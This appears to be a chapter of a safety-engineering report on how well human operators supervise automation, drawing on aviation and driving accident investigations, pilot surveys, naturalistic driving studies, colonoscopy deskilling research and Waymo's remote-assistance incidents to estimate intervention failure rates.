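In nearly all of these experiments, the experimenters gave participants a case and asked for a decision. This tests whether people can understand a wrong output and choose the right response, but largely not whether they would notice it and act in time. Also, an AI that advises a physician does nothing until she responds, whereas an autonomous pump delivers its dose unless a nurse intervenes, so a nurse who is busy elsewhere has in effect accepted the dose.

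In other ways the nurse is better placed than the participants. The physicians in Schlicker's study had no patient to examine and no vital signs to consult, while the nurse can take a blood sample and may see the effects of a wrong dose over the next few hours. Success rates under continuous supervision could therefore be higher or lower than those in advice trials.

Researchers have begun to make the tasks more realistic. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks. The study instead tested an AI that made suggestions while a physician was still questioning the patient. For the pump, a more realistic test would give nurses a simulated shift with several patients, other work to do and one or two unannounced wrong doses, and would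 count as a failure every wrong dose that nobody looked at. One shift would still be too short to show whether months of accepting good advice had weakened the nurses' skill at setting doses.

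## What accident investigations show

Accidents often involve operators who are in real danger and whose automation had worked reliably for months before its first failure. Few experiments can give operators such a long period of reliable automation. Investigators can also compare what the operators did with what the manufacturer had assumed they would do.

### Boeing 737 MAX: one faulty sensor, several alarms

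A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software meant to lower the aircraft's nose when its angle to the oncoming air became too steep. MCAS did this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. The software followed rules written by engineers and had no AI component, but pilots had no reason to expect it before the first crash because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

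The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) set out both timelines in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). As the Lion Air aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall. His airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS trimmed it down again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every input, but the last few only partly.

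Before the second crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told pilots how to recognise the fault and which switches would disconnect the electric trim. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS first trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. Three seconds after it stopped, the captain partly reversed the movement. MCAS activated again and the captain countered it. The crew discussed the switches and apparently used them. This was the right step, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling back to stay level. The flight recorder shows the electric trim working again about 32 seconds before impact. Five seconds later, MCAS activated again and the nose dropped.

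Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate without cause. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls and act immediately to relieve the force on the column. It also assumed that if the trim kept running, they would follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

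Indonesian investigators put the assumed pilot response time at three seconds in their final report on the Lion Air crash (2019). A US House committee put it at four seconds in 2020, and reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator, with a result he judged catastrophic. The captain of the Ethiopian Airlines flight first used the trim switches about 12 seconds after the stabiliser began to move, though he may already have been pulling back on the column.

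Boeing checked its assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The test pilots could see the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and feel the column grow heavier. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the column did not shake and there were no airspeed or altitude alerts. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. A hospital would make the same mistake if it tested how nurses respond to an overdose alarm alone, when the sensor fault that caused the overdose would also set off three other alarms.

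The real stabiliser movement was probably also harder to recognise than Boeing had supposed. Boeing expected pilots to identify a runaway stabiliser by its continuous movement, but MCAS moved the stabiliser for a few seconds, stopped, and started again after the pilots had corrected it.

Boeing's poorly tested assumption that pilots would respond in time also affected the design of MCAS. Because of this assumption, Boeing rated an unwanted activation of the system as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and the lower rating meant that MCAS had to meet less strict safety requirements.

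The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure and that the FAA develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots. The problem was already known in 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry found no method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design.

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 after Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once each time the angle became too steep, and never trim further than pilots could counter with the column alone. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to require that safety assessments of significant design changes account for realistic pilot response times. The act also set a deadline after which new airliners would need a modern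 crew-alerting system, although Congress later conditionally exempted two MAX models. In 2024 the FAA replaced its 1988 guidance on system safety assessment.

The redesign is the most dependable of these changes because it leaves pilots with less to correct. Assuming a "realistic" response time is better than assuming an immediate one, but someone still has to measure how long pilots take with all the alarms sounding.

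### Air France 447: four minutes without a diagnosis

The NTSB compared the MAX crews' situation with that of Air France 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in its final report (2012).

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot, with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. When the airspeed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The pilot who took over pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning began 46 seconds after the disconnection and lasted 54 seconds. The captain returned about a minute and a half into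 the emergency. The airspeed readings were wrong for only about the first minute, but the crew never identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

The stall warning may have made things worse. Its designers had made it stop when the measured speed was too low to be valid, which happened as the stall deepened. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the measured speed became valid again and the warning came back, so a pilot who tried to learn from the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was wrong.

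According to the NTSB, the BEA also concluded that the successive failure messages on the displays did not enable the crew to diagnose the problem quickly or connect the messages with the right procedure. The BEA found that this procedure is based on the assumption that a crew will first keep control of the aircraft and then diagnose the failure well enough to choose the right checklist. This crew lost control of the aircraft and their understanding of the situation at the same time, and never started the checklist for unreliable airspeed.

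### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at 45 mph (72 km/h), and Uber employed the operator in the driver's seat to watch it and step in. In *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, Appicharla (2026) quotes the NTSB's summary of the crash. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second loop of an established test route. The NTSB's full report (2019) gives the changing classifications:

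| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | It reclassifies her as "other", an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | It becomes a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It becomes "other" again |
| 1.2 | It becomes a bicycle in the car's path, and a one-second suppression of braking begins |
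| About 1 | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The system predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. It therefore repeatedly treated a moving woman as a stationary object that had just appeared. At a walking pace of 1.3 metres per second, she would have covered about seven metres, or roughly two traffic lanes, in 5.6 seconds. A stationary object two lanes away is no danger, so the system's predictions did not call for braking until she was almost in front of the car.

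Uber's engineers had added the suppression to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard unnecessarily. They had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the car drove itself. If a crash was imminent and the car could not avoid it within its normal braking limits, the design relied on the operator to intervene. The alert sounded only when the suppression ended, a fifth of a second before impact, so until then she had to detect the system's mistake herself.

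An attentive operator would probably have had enough time. The car travelled roughly 110 metres after it first detected the woman. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, could have stopped from 45 mph in about

20.1 × 1.5 + 20.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 59 metres.

But the operator was looking down towards her phone. We can only infer what she expected of the car, though someone who looks away for that long presumably expects it to drive safely without her.

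The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of safeguards against complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors seldom reviewed the recordings, which Uber could have used to check its claim that operators would watch the road.

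### Drivers who supervise their own cars

Private owners supervise driver-assistance systems without an employer to check on them. In May 2016, near Williston in Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed, failed to brake for a lorry crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. According to *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), Tesla said in its first statement that the driver had not noticed the white trailer against a bright sky either. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing lorries, and that the design let drivers disengage from driving for long periods.

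The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reached a similar conclusion in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do, and found Tesla's checks on drivers' attention too weak. Foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. In 59 of the 109 crashes for which NHTSA could make an estimate, an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard for at least five seconds before the crash. Tesla had already recalled about 2 million vehicles in December 2023, but more crashes followed, and NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

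Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways but requires them to watch the road. In early 2024, cars using it hit stationary vehicles at night in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered. The NTSB published its findings as *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

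Ford had designed its cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, because its sensors could mistake signs and bridges for cars and make the car brake suddenly in traffic. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but did not mention this limit. An owner whose car had often slowed for stopped traffic at lower speeds could reasonably have expected it to do so at 70 mph. Ford told the NTSB that it would not have expected automatic emergency braking, a separate system, to react in such conditions either, so avoiding the crash depended on the driver.

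Ford used a gaze-tracking camera to check that drivers watched the road. The system triggered an alert after a driver looked away for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road could reset the timer. A driver could therefore repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance back for 0.2, spending 96% of the time looking away without ever receiving an alert.

The San Antonio driver was travelling at 75 mph and following directions on the central screen to a charging station. He had a clear view of the stationary car for about 12 seconds. He received alerts for looking away 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen for a total of four seconds and glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout those five seconds.

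The NTSB cites laboratory research that helps to explain why brief glances were not enough. People who expect hazards can detect an obvious one in less than half a second of video. But when only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, people given a brief look at each scene missed 57% of the hazards. The driver was on a highway with little traffic late in the evening, where he would hardly have expected a stationary car.

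In the Philadelphia crash, the monitoring system recorded the driver as looking forward throughout the last five seconds. She was driving at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone, and the NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit. An image from two seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators asked another driver to look at a phone held in the same position in the same model of car, the system consistently classified him as looking through the windscreen. A record of forward gaze is therefore weak evidence that a driver is in a position to notice an obstacle, and even weaker evidence that she will respond to it.

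Federal scrutiny of BlueCruise began in April 2024. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation in January 2025, it counted four crashes and three deaths. According to the agency's announcement, as quoted by Teslarati, one aim was to evaluate drivers' ability to respond when a situation exceeds the system's limits. NHTSA then asked Ford for details of the system in *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025). In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that Ford change its monitoring to detect repeated short distractions and distinguish glances at the road from glances at a phone. It also wanted BlueCruise to work only with automatic emergency braking switched on.

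Similar cases continued through 2026. NHTSA had opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes involving driver assistance since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). The latest at that point followed a June crash into a house in Texas that killed a woman. In September, a lawmaker called on the agency to act against misuse, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). That month NHTSA also began to investigate openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, 2026).

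By contrast, the Teslas in two other fatal crashes were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). The drivers might have needed to get the cars moving again. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops from the public reports, so outsiders cannot tell what situation the drivers faced.

### Where the interventions failed

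An operator has to notice a problem, understand it, choose the right response and act in time. In these accidents, the response failed at different steps. The Uber operator noticed the danger too late, and the San Antonio driver apparently noticed it only at impact, if at all. The Air France crew noticed at once that something was wrong but never understood what. The Lion Air crew repeatedly countered the nose-down trim without finding the cause. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently found the right switches, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim.

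The accidents therefore need different remedies. An earlier alarm might have saved the pedestrian in Tempe, but the MAX crews already had more alarms than they could interpret. Extra time would have helped the Tempe operator more than the Air France crew, who had over four minutes to respond.

In all these accidents, though, the failure that required the operator to intervene also made it harder to do so. The MAX's faulty sensor activated MCAS and set off misleading alerts. The blocked tubes on the Airbus caused the autopilot to disconnect and left the pilots without reliable airspeed readings. In the cars, the software didn't recognise the hazard in time to brake or to warn the driver.

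This matters for any safety case that treats the operator as an independent safeguard. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system fails dangerously once in 1,000 trips and that operators normally miss one problem in 100. If system failures and operator misses were independent, they would coincide once in 100,000 trips. But if the system's failure also confuses operators or leaves them without a warning, and they miss half of these failures, the two will coincide once in 2,000 trips, which is 50 times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

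The accidents also differ in the operators' training and what they were doing. The pilots were professionals trying to save the aircraft, while both Ford drivers were distracted and one had been drinking. More training in monitoring might have done little for the driver who had been drinking, and the Lion Air crew would not have learned about MCAS by paying closer attention. Only some of the cars' systems contained AI components, and neither aircraft's did, so the aviation cases are evidence about how operators supervise automation and respond to surprise, not about machine learning.

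### Hindsight

Investigators know the outcome of an accident, and this can distort their judgement. Appicharla describes hindsight bias, which leads people to exaggerate what those involved could have foreseen, and outcome bias, which leads them to judge a decision by its result. Anyone who reads about Air France 447 knows from the start that the aircraft stalled, but the pilots had to work this out at night from contradictory instruments.

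Dobbe draws on the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who holds that operator error is a product of the environment where it occurs. On this view, investigators should ask why an action made sense to the operator at the time. The NTSB's report on the Boeing 737 MAX largely avoids blaming the pilots, because it examines Boeing's assumptions and, as the NTSB's chairman stressed, does not analyse what the pilots did.

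Investigators can partly guard against hindsight bias by looking at how other drivers responded to the same hazard. In San Antonio, a driver ahead of the Ford narrowly avoided the same stationary car by changing lanes faster than usual. This supports the NTSB's conclusion that the Ford driver had enough opportunity to identify the hazard and start to avoid it. In Philadelphia, the driver ahead swerved around the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers. The NTSB appropriately claims only that an attentive driver travelling at the speed limit would probably have had time to see the hazard and at least begin to avoid it.

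Investigators also have to infer what operators expected. The NTSB attributed the San Antonio driver's distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise, but it never interviewed him. Its evidence was mainly where he had looked and signs that he understood the system. People also stare at navigation screens when driving without assistance, so this reasoning is open to Dekker and Hollnagel's charge of circularity. The NTSB also cites other studies in which drivers did more things unrelated to driving while using such systems, which gives its reasoning some support. The driver's own account would not have settled the matter, since he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

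Missing data make these inferences harder. The main BlueCruise computer recorded nothing of the San Antonio crash and only two seconds of data from before the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB wrote that without Ford's help, neither it nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on.

### The surprises that ended well

Accident investigations rarely include the occasions when an operator dealt with a failure successfully. To estimate how often operators fail, a developer needs to know

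failures to intervene ÷ occasions that required intervention,

and accident reports supply at most the first number. Ten crashes into stopped cars could come from 20 occasions on which the driver needed to act, or from 20,000. Drivers would have failed half the time in the first case and once in 2,000 times in the second, yet the crash reports could be identical. NHTSA's 59 cases have the same limitation. They show that drivers in many crashes had time to respond, but not how many other drivers used that time.

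Even the count of crashes may be incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash after two weeks, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, from the NTSB.

Investigators sometimes also study incidents that operators handled successfully. The BEA studied 13 other flights on which Airbus aircraft of the same family lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising, and the crews kept control on all of them. This makes it unlikely that crews usually lost control after such a failure, but 13 successes are compatible with crews losing control about one time in five. The sample also included only flights with usable crew reports and recordings, so it may not be typical.

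A single accident can refute a claim that operators will always respond correctly. It can also reveal untested conditions that can lead to failure, such as the combination of alarms on the Boeing 737 MAX. A developer can then recreate those conditions in a simulator and measure how often operators respond correctly.

Successful interventions can teach as much as failed ones, if someone reports them fully. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. They noticed the unwanted trim, switched it off, switched it on again, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. They flew on to their destination, trimming by hand. After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. According to Indonesia's final report, he did not mention the shaking column or the switches that had solved the problem. The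 next crew took off without knowing about either.

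## Surveys and observation of systems in service

Investigators looked into how one Lion Air crew had coped with the faulty sensor only because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight. When a surprise ends well and no accident follows, usually nobody investigates it. To find out how common such surprises are, researchers have to ask operators about them or record operators at work.

### What airline pilots report

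In *Automation surprise* (2017), de Boer and Hurts asked 200 Dutch airline pilots about the last time the automation had made them exclaim something like "What is it doing now?" De Boer and Hurts estimated that this happened to each pilot about three times a year. The median pilot flew 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise every 110 flights. Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft into a state the crew did not want, and only one led to damage. A pilot could expect an event serious enough to report once every one to three years.

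Many of the surprises were probably brief. One pilot described programming a new approach while already flying one, which can make the aircraft turn back towards the start. The pilot knew why this happened but was still surprised for a fraction of a second. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex flight modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same survey to test whether complacency causes surprises. Dekker had criticised the concept of complacency years earlier. Pilots named a system malfunction as one cause of 63% of the 180 surprises they described. They named wrong manual input in 24%, lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems in 19%, and too much trust or complacency in only 12%. After the surprise, 59% of pilots trusted the automation as much as before. De Boer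 and Dekker concluded that surprises come mainly from pilots' difficulty in understanding complex automation.

The survey supports this conclusion less well than the researchers suggest. They counted "system malfunction" as a sign that pilots had misunderstood the system, because real malfunctions are rare in aviation. That may be right, but the pilots answered that the system had malfunctioned. The 12% for too much trust also can't be compared directly with the 63%, because it is a share of all 315 causes that pilots named, while the 63% is a share of surprises. Pilots blamed too much trust for 38 of the 180 surprises, or 21%. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is also a share of surprises, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

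Pilots also said they had noticed 89% of the surprises themselves, without help from an alarm or a colleague. Pilots can't report surprises they never discovered, so the survey can't show how often they miss unexpected behaviour. A safety case should therefore not use the 89% as a detection rate.

Surveys can also reveal whether operators use what they learned in training. One large European airline teaches pilots a "reset" for startle and surprise, in which they announce it, sit back, breathe slowly, relax their muscles and check on the other pilot. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery from startle and surprise*, found that 217 of the 239 pilots who responded had experienced startle or surprise in flight, but only 85 of them had ever used the reset. One reason pilots gave for not using it was the urge to act quickly, so the method may be hardest to use when it would help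 most. Of the 85 who had used it, 71 found it moderately or very useful. The respondents were a small share of the airline's roughly 3,500 pilots, and those who liked the method may have been more willing to answer. Even so, a record that every pilot has completed the training is poor evidence that they will use it.

### Voluntary incident reports

Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and other aviation staff through its Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA generally cannot use these reports to punish those who file them, which makes it easier to admit a mistake. The system's newsletter, *CALLBACK*, has published accounts of aircraft that entered a mode the pilot had not selected and then did something the pilot did not expect. Developers can learn from such accounts how a surprise unfolds, including details that no flight recorder captures, such as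 what the pilot thought the aircraft was doing.

They are much less useful for estimating how often surprises happen. According to the FAA's *Business Rules* for the data, fewer than 20% of submitted reports enter the database, and reports about accidents go to the NTSB instead. Nobody knows how many surprised pilots file no report. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an article in the online aviation safety encyclopaedia SKYbrary, warns that people often wrongly treat the database as statistically valid.

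Selective reporting can make the share of serious surprises look much larger than it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that pilots have 10,000 surprises in a year, of which 100 are serious. If they report half of the serious ones and 1 in 100 of the rest, the database will contain 50 serious surprises and 99 minor ones. About a third of the reports will describe serious surprises, although only 1% of all surprises are serious.

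Sharma and Ganuthula (2026), in *Human Factors Associated With Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation*, searched 38,655 of these reports for words that suggest startle or surprise and found them in 6.8%, or 2.7% with a stricter list of words. Loss of control of the aircraft was mentioned in 7.1% of the reports with such words and 3.0% of the others. Startle may explain some of this difference, but the search words included "panic", "scared" and "shaken", which a pilot is more likely to write after losing control for any reason. Analysts recorded fatigue in 4.2% of the startle reports and 2.3% of the rest. This link is less open to the same objection, though a tired pilot may also describe the same event differently.

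### Drivers over weeks and months

In a naturalistic driving study, volunteers make their usual journeys in cars fitted with cameras and recorders. Unlike incident reports, the recordings include uneventful driving.

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave 29 volunteers a Volvo to drive for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. Drivers were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do other things with their eyes and hands when using Pilot Assist than when driving unassisted, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. Malay Mail (2024) reported that they were distracted for about 30% of the time they used it. Some became more distracted as they got used to the system, while others were distracted from the start.

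A companion study followed 14 people who had never used Tesla's Autopilot before, according to the news site Quartz. The trade site Electronics360 reports that the drivers triggered 3,858 attention warnings over more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, or about one every three miles. They typically responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the steering wheel, and many soon learned how long they could wait between reminders. In effect, the warnings trained them to nudge the wheel, so a manufacturer that counted prompt responses as proof of supervision would also count distracted drivers who nudged the wheel as attentive.

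Automating the steering as well as the speed seems to affect whether drivers keep their hands on the wheel. In an earlier IIHS field study, drivers using Pilot Assist were more likely to take both hands off the wheel than when driving manually, but drivers using only adaptive cruise control, which doesn't steer, were not. Some drivers in the second group looked at or picked up their phones more often with cruise control on, and this increased as they became familiar with it.

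The road and the choice of measurement can also affect the result. The AAA Foundation, an American road-safety research body, tested drivers before and after they used a partly automated car for six to eight weeks. By the end, they paid less attention to driving with the automation on, at least on easier roads. Behavioural measures showed the change more clearly than physiological ones, so a developer who had relied on physiological measures might have concluded that nothing had changed.

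Drivers choose when to switch the automation on, which makes these comparisons hard to interpret. If they use it mostly on quiet motorways, where they would have been tempted to check their phones anyway, the automation will look more distracting than it is. Road choice is less likely to explain distraction that grows over several weeks in the same driver, unless the driver also moves to easier roads. Studies of 29 and 14 people are also too small to capture many real failures. They are good evidence about whether drivers are ready to step in, but not about how often drivers would succeed.

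### Colonoscopists before and after AI

Skilled professionals may also perform differently without AI once they are used to having it. In colonoscopy, the adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared this rate at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced an AI that points out suspected growths. After the introduction, the date of each examination determined whether the doctor used the AI, and the study compared only examinations done without it.

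The share of patients in whom unaided doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this 6-point drop. The drop remained after statistical adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex. The study's lead authors told GI & Hepatology News, in an article on The Hospitalist's website, that all the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

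The main objection is that the study had no comparison group of clinics that went without AI over the same six months, so anything else that changed could explain the fall. Counting examinations with AI, the clinics' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. The detection rate also doesn't show how often doctors missed adenomas, because nobody knows how many patients had them.

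Results from the examinations with AI add to the doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% when they had worked without it earlier, according to The Lancet's press release *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*. Such systems usually raise detection in trials, so busier clinics or different patients may have lowered the rate both with and without AI. The AI might also have made doctors less attentive even while they were using it, and the study provides no way to distinguish between these explanations.

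If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors had probably not forgotten how to recognise an adenoma after only three months. Budzyń and Romańczyk described a change in behaviour, and Scientific American reports that the study suggests people used to AI may become less motivated and focused without it. Bainbridge suggested that operators keep their skills by working manually for part of each shift, but these doctors were still doing almost half of their examinations without AI, so if the effect is real, regular practice did not prevent it. A hospital that expects nurses to set insulin doses by hand whenever the pump fails should therefore test how well they do so after months of using the pump.

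Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, says researchers need to confirm the result with further studies. Introducing AI to clinics at different times, in random order, would be a much better test.

### Remote staff who assist driverless cars

Driverless taxi companies employ people who can help the vehicles from a distance. In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about these staff. In published replies, Aurora (2026), Tesla, Waymo, Zoox and others distinguish remote assistance, where a person gives the vehicle information or advice, from remote driving. Most of the companies said their staff could not drive the vehicles. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

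The staff mainly respond to requests. At Waymo, a car's software may send a request about anything from the cleanliness of the interior to a path around an obstacle. An available agent answers, usually within seconds, and then waits for a request from another car. Waymo said in its reply that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 40 cars. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can also see what the car is about to do.

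These operators do not have to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, which people do badly. But the system must detect that it needs help, and if it is confidently wrong, it may send no request. Operators also join in the middle of a situation they have not been following, answer one question, and move on to the next case. Waymo assesses them partly on how long they take, which might encourage hasty answers.

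The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car that correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

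The companies had all told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would disregard dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), his office's report, argues that this incident casts doubt on that claim. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but checking an operator's answer is much harder when the car requested help because its software could not settle the question with confidence. The safeguard against a mistaken operator is therefore weakest when the car most needs the operator. Aurora requires its driverless lorries to remain safe if nobody answers a request, for example by pulling off the road, but this does not protect against a wrong answer.

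It seems unlikely that the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture, which Markey's office also asked about. The office's report links the lack of US licences to Waymo's overseas staff, and this agent was in Michigan. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres, which is far too short to matter when the bus is standing still. A poor view or a hurried answer would fit the facts better, but the NTSB has not yet established the cause.

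Waymo had announced a recall in December 2025 to update the software of 3,067 cars after incidents with school buses. Another car passed a bus on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In the January case, the car had stopped correctly before the agent made the mistake, so an update that only improved stopping would not have prevented it.

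### From near misses to rates

Nobody outside the companies can say how often remote staff make such mistakes. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of its cars' performance, because most are resolved before an agent answers. That may be true, but a regulator judging the staff would need to know how many questions they answered and how many answers were wrong.

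It would also need to count how often the situation being studied arose. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from a federal official, reports that Austin's school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses by November 2025. When NHTSA opened its investigation after a single incident, it inferred from Waymo's mileage, about two million miles a week, that there had probably been others. This was a sensible use of mileage, but dividing the 19 cases by miles driven would give a misleading rate, because most of those miles involve no school bus. The rate at which cars fail to stop should be calculated per stopped bus they met, and the remote staff's error rate per question they had to answer about one.

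With the right count, data from service can test an assumption that a developer made before deployment. Suppose a hospital's safety case assumes that nurses respond too late to 1 in 100 of the pump's overdose alarms. In the first six months there are 200 alarms, and nurses respond too late to seven. If the assumption were correct, the hospital should expect about two late responses, and the chance of seven or more would be

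1 − Σ C(200, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(200−k) ≈ 0.4%,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to 6 and C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k alarms from 200. The hospital should conclude that the assumption was probably wrong and revise the safety case. But if there had been 2,000 alarms, it should have expected about 20 late responses, and seven would be better than it had assumed. A hospital that collected only reports of near misses could not tell these situations apart.

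The calculation treats the alarms as independent. If all seven late responses came on one night when half the staff were ill, the hospital would have learned more about staffing than about how nurses normally respond.

An alarm log also leaves out wrong doses that triggered no alarm. To find those, the hospital could ask a pharmacist to recalculate a random sample of doses. Suppose she checks 3,000, finds six errors and learns that nurses had caught two. The best estimate is that nurses catch a third of the pump's errors, but with only six cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 78%. The more reliable the pump, the more doses she would have to check to narrow that range.

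## Finding hazards in the interaction before deployment

Developers learn about operators' mistakes from in-service data only after those mistakes have affected patients or passengers. They can find some of the same hazards earlier by studying the design. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm, such as an aircraft climbing without limit while its pilot expects it to level off. Analysts can use a computer to search for such states, trace an operator's unsafe actions back to false beliefs, or work through a list of prompts about each exchange between person and machine.

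### Searching for mode confusion by computer

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain entered this altitude, which armed altitude capture, a setting that makes the autopilot stop climbing at the chosen height. As the aircraft approached 5,000 feet, the autopilot automatically changed to a levelling-off mode and disarmed capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to climb faster. This cancelled the levelling-off mode, and with capture also off, nothing was set to stop the climb. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute. The captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm," and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

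Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, showed how a computer can find this kind of problem in a design. He described both the autopilot and the pilot's mental model as state machines, which list the states something can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. A program called a model checker then tries the events in every possible order and reports any sequence after which the two machines disagree.

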